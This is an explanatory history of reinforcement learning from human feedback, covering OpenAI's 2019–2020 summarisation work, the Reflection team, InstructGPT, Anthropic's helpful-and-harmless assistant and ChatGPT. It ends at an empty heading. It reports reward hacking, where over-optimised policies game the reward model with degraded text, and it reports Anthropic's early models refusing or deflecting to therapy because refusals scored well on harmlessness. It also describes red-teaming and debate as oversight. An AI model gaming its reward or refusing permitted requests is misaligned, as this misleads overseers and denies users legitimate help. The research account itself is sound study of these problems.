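The paper's main text gives 38% for cheerfulness and 46% for TL;DR as the rates at which researchers agreed with labellers, but in the appendix table these are the rates at which two labellers agreed with each other. The table is probably right, because that appendix explains how the researchers made the estimates.

This difference affects how to read the copying result. In the table, labellers judging Reddit summaries agreed with one another more than with the researchers, which would be expected if they shared a standard that the researchers did not. For cheerfulness, they agreed with the researchers more than with one another. This is weak evidence, since the figures for researchers have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The 100 comparisons also used outputs from GPT-2 before any feedback, when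 it seldom copied whole sentences, so a liking for copying can't be the only thing the labellers had in common.

### What the researchers took from it

Ziegler and colleagues thought that poor data had held them back more than anything else, and they blamed much of that on collecting it online (while the policy was training). Their system always kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labellers, typically received an answer within about half an hour, and refitted the reward model 19 times during a run. Online collection made no difference for the style tasks. It seemed to be worth the trouble for summaries, although the paper is inconsistent about how much it helped. According to the introduction, labellers preferred the online policy on TL;DR 71% of the time to one trained only on comparisons of the original GPT-2's outputs. The table of results gives 64% for TL;DR and 65% for CNN/Daily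 Mail. All of these figures favour online collection, but they rest on very few training runs. In the same table, the TL;DR model trained on 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which shows how noisy such results can be.

Because labels were collected while the policy trained, a bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training would break the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch off the live labelling to find it. Live labelling also made quality control harder. Scale AI mixed in test questions whose answers trusted labellers had already agreed on, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the test questions came from the original GPT-2, so they resembled the real questions less and less as the policy changed. By the time Scale AI caught a careless worker, some of that person's answers might already have shaped the reward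 model. The researchers proposed working in batches, training the policy against a frozen reward model and collecting the next comparisons only when that was done. Labels could then take days to arrive, which would leave time to check them.

The researchers had also hoped to share parameters between the reward model and the policy. This would have reduced computation, and they thought it might help keep the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. Several attempts failed because the policy had far more training examples than the reward model. To maintain the shared network's performance on both tasks, they had to train on the comparisons many times, and it began to overfit, memorizing particular examples rather than learning general patterns. They kept the networks separate and left the idea to others.

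The low agreement between researchers showed how ambiguous the question put to labellers was. One summary might be accurate but miss the point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong, and honest people will weigh those faults differently. The researchers therefore suggested that labellers describe a summary's faults or correct them. Two people may name different problems but still agree that both are real, which makes it easier to spot a labeller who isn't trying. The researchers routinely judged outputs themselves because they trusted their own effort, but the same ambiguity made them uneasy about publishing the results, and they reported only the accuracy counts from those checks.

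The last lesson came from a bug, introduced while reorganising the code, that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured whatever labellers would like least. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to ordinary language while training pushed it towards the lowest possible ratings. The task was to write cheerful fiction, and labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

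The researchers proposed borrowing the Andon cord, which workers on Toyota's assembly lines pull to stop production when they see a fault. With a similar mechanism, any labeller could have stopped the run. This is a sensible precaution for online collection, where labellers see the policy's outputs as it trains. It would help less with the batched collection that the researchers also recommended, because labellers wouldn't see the new policy's outputs until training ended.

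### A second attempt

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts with larger models and a different approach to labelling. They didn't train on news, because copying an article's opening sentences already works so well there. They fine-tuned pretrained models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on the posters' own summaries and collected about 65,000 comparisons in batches. Labellers compared two summaries at a time, instead of choosing among four as in 2019.

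OpenAI's account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, says that the 2019 labellers had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed a reason to hurry. The researchers read many summaries themselves before writing a definition of a good one. They trained each labeller in that standard, answered questions in a shared chat room, held one-on-one video calls and tracked how often labellers agreed with them.

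Stiennon and colleagues reported that labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the posters, and 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. Part of the preference was due to length, because labellers tended to like longer summaries and the models trained with feedback learned to use nearly all the space allowed. After correcting for length, OpenAI estimated that the 70% would fall to about 65%.

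These percentages are lower than the 96% of 2019, even though the model was clearly better. A win rate depends on the judges as well as the outputs, and the 2020 labellers no longer gave credit simply for copying. The posters' summaries were also a modest standard to beat. Labellers gave 7 out of 7 for overall quality to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model and only 23% of the human-written ones. They still found inaccurate statements in some of the model's summaries.

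The models also summarised CNN/Daily Mail articles, although all the comparisons they had learned from were between summaries of Reddit posts. The news articles are more than twice as long as the posts and written in a different style. After adjusting for summary length, labellers rated the larger model's summaries above the human-written ones. The models had seen plenty of news in pretraining, so the subject matter was familiar, but what they had learned about summarising wasn't tied to Reddit.

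The researchers also used news articles to revisit the oddest result of 2019. Despite their training, the new labellers again preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. Those sentences were about 50% longer, which explains part of the preference, but they stayed slightly ahead after a correction for length. The 2019 labellers' shortcut therefore only partly explains the earlier result. The human-written summaries in that dataset are not very good, so imitating them perfectly would have been a poor goal.

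### Training too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising harder against a fixed reward model by training a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asking labellers to judge the summaries. Quality rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. In an example from OpenAI, a 28-year-old man's post asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The over-trained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and later demanded, with some swearing, that a policy be changed.

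This failure differs from the copying in 2019. The 2019 reward model correctly predicted what labellers would choose, but their choices weren't what the researchers wanted. In the gymnastics case, the reward model was wrong about the labellers, who could see that the summary was terrible. A stronger KL penalty or new comparisons can help when the reward model is wrong, but more comparisons from the same labellers would only have reinforced the copying in 2019. Later researchers measured the rise and fall in quality much more precisely.

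### Whether the lessons explain the improvement

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues adopted batched collection, as their predecessors had recommended. They also separated the networks more thoroughly. The reinforcement learning algorithm uses a third network, alongside the reward model and the policy, to predict the reward an unfinished output will receive. They gave this network its own parameters as well, because early updates to it could otherwise damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. They did not adopt the suggestion that labellers describe faults, but kept asking for comparisons and dealt with the ambiguity by teaching labellers how to weigh one fault against another. OpenAI listed corrections and explanations as options to try later. Neither account of the 2020 work mentions anything like an Andon cord.

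Agreement rates are the best evidence that better labelling mattered. In 2019, labellers agreed with researchers on Reddit summaries far less often than researchers agreed with one another. By 2020 that gap had disappeared. Labellers agreed with researchers about 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The percentages from the two years can't be compared directly, because chance agreement was 25% in 2019, with four options, and 50% in 2020, with two.

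Model size is a weaker explanation. The smaller of the 2020 models had less than twice as many parameters as the GPT-2 of 2019, and it did better than a model nine times its size trained to imitate human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had already tried starting from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and got accurate summaries of only 11 out of 30 Reddit posts. But along with the labelling, the 2020 team also changed the pretrained models, which were better, and the set of posts, which was filtered. No experiment varied the labelling alone, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the batches, the hourly pay or the video calls.

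In both years, the people whose comparisons trained the models also evaluated them. Ziegler and colleagues had called this practice "perilous" because a policy learns its labellers' quirks along with their standards. The labellers' close agreement with the researchers reduced the problem in 2020, but the drift towards longer summaries shows that it remained.

A fairer test of the method would have spent the same money on good demonstrations. The imitation models learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the policies trained on human feedback also learned from the judgments of paid contractors with careful instructions. OpenAI did not run this test because of the cost. Its results show that training on comparisons from well-trained labellers beats imitating mediocre summaries, but they don't show whether imitating excellent ones would have done as well. Training on human feedback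 also took a lot of computation, with about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

The remedy for bad labels was to train labellers until they judged as the researchers did. This is reasonable for summaries, where people can settle on a rough standard. OpenAI warned that it would probably be wrong for tasks on which people disagree about what the model should do, and recommended that developers involve affected groups in setting the standard and hire members of those groups as labellers. The approach also requires labellers to be able to check the work. Labellers could read a Reddit post in a minute or two, but the following year Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise novels that the labellers had not read.

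## How the first team at OpenAI worked

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) was the work of an OpenAI team called Reflection. In late 2020 the team had seven members, who also directed about 70 paid workers. Its members left several accounts of how they worked, including slides from 2019 and a job advertisement from 2020.

### Safety at OpenAI in 2019

In *Safety at OpenAI*, the slides for an April 2019 talk, Irving (2019) divided the company into capability, safety and policy. Capability researchers tried to get more out of machine learning, partly through "hero tasks", hard problems such as the video game Dota that they took on to learn from the attempt. Policy staff tried to make the outside world friendlier to safety work, for example by building trust between AI laboratories so that they would not race each other. They also had to consider what OpenAI should do with an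 AGI if it built one.

Safety had four subteams.

| Subteam | Question | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | What do people want, and what would they still endorse after thinking it over? | Asking people questions and training models on the answers |
| Clarity | What is a neural network "really thinking" when it does a task? | Interpreting networks, and later removing harmful "thoughts" |
| Robustness | What happens if developers train for the right objective? | Accidents during training, inputs that trigger bad behaviour, and whether a system can tell when it is uncertain |
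| Foresight | How do neural networks change as they get larger? | Helping to predict whether and when AGI might arrive |

The Robustness team could assume that the objective was right, because finding the right objective was Reflection's job. Reflection hoped to use Clarity's methods for looking inside networks. Irving wanted to use debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and he thought one debater should be able to show the judge a malicious thought inside the other. That would require Clarity's methods, and he said the details were unclear.

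Safety and capability work also overlapped. Irving listed natural language as a capability topic, but Reflection could do little without good language models. Alec Radford, who worked on GPT-2, was an author of Reflection's 2019 paper on fine-tuning that model. Foresight's findings could serve either purpose, since predicting how networks improve with size also shows how much a company would gain from building bigger ones.

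### Four years, three leaders

When Christiano began the 2017 project on learning from comparisons, he considered having a computer program supply the feedback. That would have been enough to show that a system could learn from a practical amount of feedback. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says that Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using feedback from real people from the start would be more compelling.

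Irving joined OpenAI in the middle of that year. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, and he was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important domain. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure for training language models because colleagues were still developing GPT-2. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

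Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. Under him, the team improved summarisation until the method seemed ready for products. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, succeeded him.

Christiano admitted that his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic, both for RLHF on text and for the next step, a prototype of amplification, which he had planned for around the end of 2018. The dates roughly match that estimate. Counting from mid-2017, he had allowed up to a year for RLHF on text, and 2.5 times that runs to the end of 2019. The team published that work in September 2019. He had allowed about 18 months for amplification, which becomes nearly four years, or spring 2021. The team's paper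 on summarising books, its first large attempt at having models help people with parts of a task, came out later that year.

### Seven people and three kinds of work

In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, Christiano divided the team's effort in late 2020 into three parts. One of them, applying basic alignment methods to OpenAI's API, took about 20% of the effort, or the work of about one and a half of the team's seven people.

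Another 60% went on tasks too hard for people to evaluate. The team was training models to summarise more text than its workers had time to read. Weaker models that handled short passages helped oversee stronger models that handled long ones. Christiano thought the idea was straightforward but the engineering was difficult. The last 20% went on conceptual research into problems that nobody knew how to oversee, and on experiments in which people debated each other.

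Christiano expected successful ideas to move from the conceptual stage to a prototype and then into deployed products. He saw this as practice for when OpenAI or another organisation deployed AI powerful enough to transform society and needed to build alignment methods into it. RLHF on text had been a failed prototype in 2017 and was on its way into the API by 2020. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed in 2018, was still at the conceptual stage in 2020.

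A team that works this way quickly learns whether its methods work for real users. This approach is less useful for failures that appear only in systems stronger than existing ones, because deployment can't yet test remedies for them. Christiano kept a fifth of the effort for conceptual work, but he described success even there as progress towards deployment.

Most people on the team did several jobs. They wrote and maintained the code for trying new training methods on large models, and supervised the training. When a model learned badly, they had to work out why and decide which fix to try first. They also designed experiments and built the software that sent work to labellers.

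One to three people maintained most pieces of code, and two to four people, all on the team, used them. The code had to be a solid base for 6 to 12 months of research and still allow experiments that nobody had thought of when writing it. A group of maintainers that small can change things quickly, but if one or two of them left, there might be nobody who understood a piece of code well.

Everyone on the team could join discussions about what to work on. Christiano explained that complicated projects seemed to go better when everyone understood why they were doing their part and watched for things that others might miss. He also wrote that the team had enough money and research ideas and was short only of excellent researchers and engineers. Even so, it planned to hire just one or two people in the following months. He told one reader that growth would depend partly on the strength of the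 applicants.

### Organising the labellers

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues worked with labellers through a software interface run by Scale AI. They sent it a text with four possible continuations or summaries, and it returned a number from 0 to 3 showing which one the labeller had picked. They explained what they wanted through written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had answered themselves. For 5% of the questions, they collected answers from five different labellers to measure how often people agreed.

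This arrangement let a small research team collect tens of thousands of judgements without managing the labelers. But the labelers could only answer with a number from 0 to 3, so they couldn't report that an instruction was confusing or that all four summaries were bad.

OpenAI managed its contractors more directly for its 2020 work on summaries. Labellers could ask what the researchers meant, in a chat room or on video calls, and the researchers could find out why someone had made an odd choice. This took far more of the researchers' time.

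By late 2020, the book project had made the work more complicated. The software collected several workers' answers to questions about a passage from a book, then ran a language model on those answers and showed the result to another person to evaluate. A careless answer at the start of this sequence could lead to mistakes by the people and models further along, whereas in 2019 it had produced one bad comparison.

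With ten workers for every member of the team, the researchers could not assign each task by hand. Their software tracked how fast and how well people worked and assigned tasks automatically. The researchers also needed an easy way to add new kinds of work or move people between tasks. Christiano's advertisement lists building this software among the team's core jobs, alongside training the models.

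### The case for social scientists

Better pay and clearer instructions help when people can judge the work, but Irving also worried about tasks that would be limited by how well people reason. In February 2019 he and Amanda Askell, then a colleague at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in the online journal Distill, and his slides in April included a short version of its argument.

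The theory in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) assumed a judge with limited abilities who never made mistakes. Real judges do make mistakes, and the paper called for experiments to test whether debate would still produce good behaviour on moral questions when the judge was biased.

In his slides, Irving guessed that judges above some threshold of quality can use debate to align systems much stronger than themselves, while debate with a worse judge achieves nothing or ends in disaster. He thought the threshold involved both reasoning ability and morality, and that people were somewhere near it. This was "mostly an educated guess", he wrote, though one that Christiano shared.

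It would be a strange coincidence if human ability were so close to the threshold, so Irving offered a historical explanation. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, and then humans took over the world within about 70,000 years, perhaps because they had crossed a similar threshold in reasoning. A species that builds a technological civilisation soon after crossing the threshold will still be close to it when it starts building AI.

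The explanation depends on the two thresholds being similar, and Irving gave no evidence that they are. Reasoning well enough to develop farming and science may be much easier than judging an argument between two superhuman systems. The explanation also leaves out morality, which Irving himself had included in the threshold.

If people are near the threshold, though, modest improvements in their judging could make a large difference to safety. Irving wanted to measure how far from the threshold they were. An experimenter would choose a subject on which the truth is known, pay debaters a bonus for winning with a lie rather than honestly, and raise the bonus until honest debaters began to lose. If it took a large bonus to make them lose, that would indicate a comfortable margin. Irving had also tried to model the threshold mathematically, but had not found a version that satisfied him.

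Unlike most machine learning researchers, social scientists are trained to run experiments on people, and Irving said that OpenAI was actively trying to hire them. Such studies didn't have to wait for better models, because people could play the debaters as well as the judge, as they did in the team's 2020 experiments. But a judge who reliably sees through a human liar might still be fooled by a much more capable AI system, so a margin measured with human debaters would have to be extrapolated, as Irving acknowledged.

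It is unclear how far OpenAI followed the advice. The 2020 advertisement was only for machine learning engineers and researchers. Others have since run the kind of study Irving wanted, with mixed conclusions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Debate raised judges' accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries from 41.3% to 57.6%. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is less encouraging about human judges.

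### Who left for Anthropic

At the end of 2020, Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and later founded Anthropic. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, disputed the widespread belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had gone with them. Hilton identified Reflection as the main group working on alignment at the time of the split, not counting interpretability research. Four of Reflection's seven members were still at OpenAI in August 2022, and none had gone to Anthropic.

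Leaving interpretability aside makes a large difference, because most of that research stopped at OpenAI after the split, as Hilton himself wrote. Chris Olah, who had led it, co-founded Anthropic. Several members of his team stayed at OpenAI, but most of them moved to other work. Most of OpenAI's researchers on the question that Irving had assigned to Clarity in 2019 therefore stopped working on it there, even though nobody left Reflection for Anthropic.

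In the discussion under Hilton's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the claim about the seven "literally true" but likely to mislead. He warned that he might be totally wrong, but his understanding was that many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety and then worked in other roles, including engineering. He believed they disagreed strongly with the leadership, mostly about safety, and that a substantial number left with Amodei, who had led much of the capabilities research. Christiano, who had been at OpenAI, supported part of this account, writing that safety-focused staff had objected to several decisions that sped up AI and that this had contributed to many departures, though not directly to his own.

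Hilton's figures and Habryka's account are compatible because they describe different groups. Amodei, for example, was not one of Hilton's seven, although he had managed Christiano's first project and co-written the 2019 paper on text. Tom Brown, another co-author of that paper, also became a founder of Anthropic, and Askell was doing alignment research there by 2021. Reflection's membership is a good guide to whether OpenAI kept the people who ran its human-feedback experiments, but a poor one to how many people who cared about safety stayed. Three of the seven, including Christiano, had also left OpenAI by August 2022, though not for Anthropic.

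Hilton later added a note to his post saying that the figure did not give a complete picture of the split, which was more complicated than he could explain there.

### The limits of insiders' accounts

Christiano wrote the 2020 advertisement to attract applicants. His 20–60–20 split describes a single moment, and nobody outside the team checked it. His 2023 recollections are part of a defence of research he had led. He is frank about missed deadlines, but his account can't establish how the project looked to people who had opposed it.

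Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, reviewed Hilton's draft, although he said the views were his own. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of his claims about OpenAI no longer held and that the company and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". He did not withdraw the figures for the seven researchers.

Critics may also have held back. One commenter under Hilton's post wrote that people had signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI, so the lack of public complaints from former staff was weaker evidence than it seemed. *What just happened?*, a later critical history, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turned "alignment research" towards making AI more capable. Its author admits to once downvoting someone's post, probably out of fear that people working on alignment would alienate OpenAI.

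The team's description of its work can't settle that criticism. Making GPT-3 follow a customer's wishes was alignment research by the team's definition, and it also made GPT-3 a better product. To judge which effect mattered more, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI would have done without the team, and a list of projects or a breakdown of effort doesn't show that.

All of these accounts also come from researchers or people who knew them, so they leave out the views of the paid workers whose judgements the models learned from. When labellers in 2019 preferred copied sentences, for example, the researchers could only guess that the labellers were trying to work quickly.

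## From research result to product

By late 2020, OpenAI could train a model to write good summaries of Reddit posts, but GPT-3, which it sold through its API, still often continued a customer's request instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with similar requests, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity.

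Ryan Lowe's team, which had split off from Christiano's research team to apply human feedback to products, took on this problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. The paper credits Lowe and Jan Leike as team leads and lists Christiano among its 20 authors. On a podcast run by Arize, a software company, the researchers said they wanted to train the model to be a useful assistant or tool, an aim that came out of OpenAI's earlier alignment work.

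### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

The project needed instructions to train on, but GPT-3's customers rarely wrote plain ones. Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts, basing some on what people on the API's waiting list said they wanted to do. OpenAI trained early models on demonstrations alone and put them on its Playground, a web page where customers could try them. The instructions customers typed there became most of the training data for later models. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered out personal information. About 46% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing and only 4% for a summary.

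OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site. It chose them by testing how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. As in 2020, the researchers trained the labellers and answered their questions in a chat room. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another about summaries.

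The first step was to fine-tune GPT-3 on labellers' own answers to about 13,000 prompts. Training made 16 passes through this data. By the usual measure, the model was overfitting after the first pass, but further passes still improved the ratings people gave its outputs.

The reward model's dataset contained about 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each. Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted because the same output appeared in several of them. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt at once. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models needed more compute and were sometimes unstable in training.

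In the last step, OpenAI trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model trained on demonstrations. This made it worse than GPT-3 at several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give people a reason to use unaligned models. To reduce it, they mixed in updates from pretraining. In the notation used earlier, with ρ now standing for the model trained on demonstrations, the policy maximises

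average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(z)

where z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets how much it counts. The extra term rewards the policy for remaining good at predicting ordinary text. With this term, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, and lost less on the other tests, though it still trailed on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead cost a lot of reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

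Fine-tuning InstructGPT took little computing compared with pretraining GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion operations per second for a day), against 3,640 for GPT-3. Fine-tuning on demonstrations took 4.9. These figures exclude failed experiments and the labellers' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues say the project cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did even with those included.

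### What InstructGPT did better

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. The table shows how often labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other versions of GPT-3 of the same size. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions.

| Alternative | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
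| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on labellers' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at all three sizes that OpenAI trained. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Models fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets probably did poorly because those datasets consist mostly of tasks with answers that a computer can mark, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted writing or ideas.

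InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3, but one of the reported results needed correcting. When a task required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues also reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the conference version later that year, they wrote only "more often" and thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated the gains. Human ratings showed a small improvement for all but the smallest InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

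InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful. Without that instruction the two were about equally toxic, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much worse than GPT-3, as one would expect from a model trained to follow instructions. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes. During training, OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness, but in the final evaluations it told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness.

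The model also accepted nonsensical premises. When a researcher asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer was that some experts believe this helps the brain come out of its altered state. At other times it hedged too much. It failed to predict what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball, perhaps because the researchers had encouraged labellers to reward humility.

Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim to have aligned the model with human values. Their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted. The customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Usually only one labeller judged each comparison, so the data often didn't show where people disagreed.

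### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning compared

It is easy to credit RLHF with the whole difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but much of it came from demonstrations. The 73% in the table measures what comparisons and reinforcement learning added to them. (Mixing in pretraining updates hardly affected preferences.)

There is no equally direct figure for the effect of the demonstrations, but comparisons with the FLAN and T0 models allow a rough estimate. FLAN and T0 won 30% and 27% of their comparisons with the model trained on demonstrations. Labellers rated both above plain GPT-3, which suggests that GPT-3 would have lost to that model at least 70% of the time. On this estimate, demonstrations improved GPT-3 about as much as reinforcement learning then improved the demonstration-trained model, and possibly more.

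The estimate is rough because the win rates don't fit on one scale. InstructGPT beat the model trained on demonstrations slightly more often than it beat GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, although labellers generally ranked the prompted GPT-3 lower. The comparison also didn't fully separate the effect of demonstrations from that of rankings, because the researchers used the reward model, which was trained on rankings, to choose which version of the demonstration-trained model to keep. Nor did they test how much that model would have improved if labellers had spent their ranking time writing more demonstrations. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries had also left this question open.

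### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic developed a similar method with fewer steps. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) used no demonstrations. Anthropic started with a 52-billion-parameter model already trained to behave as if it had been given the company's long prompt of sample conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with the model about anything they liked. At each turn, they saw two possible replies and picked one to continue the conversation.

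The crowdworkers did two jobs. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and largely let the crowdworkers decide what those two terms meant.

Anthropic also controlled data quality less strictly than OpenAI. About 20 workers produced 80% of the early data, and Anthropic chose which of them to keep by reading samples of their writing, assuming that people who wrote well would judge well. Crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, while OpenAI's labellers in 2020 agreed with its researchers 77% of the time. The method still worked, which suggests that a large and varied set of noisy comparisons can substitute for a smaller, cleaner one.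 But the workers rarely checked facts, and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its models roughly weekly and had crowdworkers use the new ones. Better models produced better replies for people to compare, and the reward model had little data on replies of that quality. To check that any improvement came from more than extra data, Bai and colleagues trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only early data and the other a mixture of early and later data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second.

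Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on either kind of comparison did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is the easiest way to score well on harmlessness, and Anthropic's method of collecting data encouraged refusals further. Because red-teamers always continued with the more harmful reply, the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of very good responses to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why the request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. In the meantime, they used more helpfulness prompts in training.

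Bai and colleagues also tested how far the reward could be trusted. They split the comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. For much of the training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain meant quadrupling the divergence. They suggest this is because, for small changes to a policy, reward rises in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence rises with its square.

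In Anthropic's experiments, the alignment tax depended on model size. Training made small models worse at standard tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when given no examples and about as well as before when given some. Anthropic did not mix in pretraining text. Both companies tested their models on HellaSwag, where OpenAI's scores fell before it added the pretraining term, while those of Anthropic's larger models rose. The companies used different models and data, so it's hard to say why their results differed.

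Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies over those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because nobody was trying to expose the model's mistakes. The helpful models also served as the starting point for *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human judgements of harm with a model's.

### ChatGPT

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and an author of the InstructGPT paper, worked on reinforcement learning before turning to human feedback. He had invented PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. He told the podcast TalkRL that he had been amazed by how smart GPT-3 was, and that the next frontier was making such models useful. He worried less about noise in people's judgements than about consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers.

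Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT, according to his biography at Stanford HAI, an AI research institute. In the launch post, OpenAI described a method much like InstructGPT's, but starting from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series. Trainers wrote dialogues with suggestions from a model, and OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI used the rankings to train reward models. It repeated the process several times.

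In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said it came from the same language model as InstructGPT. He must have meant a later InstructGPT, since the models in the 2022 paper started from GPT-3. The team had added conversational data and adjusted the training a little, and didn't want to oversell this as a fundamental advance. Fedus said the conversational data turned out to have a big effect.

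### The case for basic solutions first

ChatGPT's success led some people who worried about AI risk to ask whether RLHF research had done more harm than good. Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which he posted soon after ChatGPT's release. He argued mainly that researchers can't work productively on the harder problems of alignment until they have built the basic solutions.

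Part of this is about persuasion, because most people won't be interested in a warning that RLHF will fail in some exotic way if nobody has built it, especially when existing models misbehave in ordinary ways. It is also about evidence. Christiano thought people in AI safety took weak arguments too seriously and would learn more about how a system fails by building and studying it. Debate and several other proposals for supervising stronger systems also need a reward learned from costly human judgements, so anyone who wants to try them must first get that part working.

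Anthropic's experience supports Christiano's argument for doing RLHF first. By training a model on their data, its researchers learned how the data encouraged evasive answers, and they used the helpful models in later research. His argument for doing RLHF in 2017 is weaker, and he admitted in the comments that there was a good objection to the timing. Most of the follow-up research worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working only on larger ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Others could have developed RLHF when it became commercially important, and his team could have spent the earlier years on research better suited to small models.

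Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would only postpone some progress. People would underestimate what models could do, then catch up suddenly when they noticed. He preferred expensive training runs to happen sooner because he expected most useful safety research to happen on systems close to being dangerous. This assumes that researchers will make good use of those systems in the time they have.

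### How much it sped up AI

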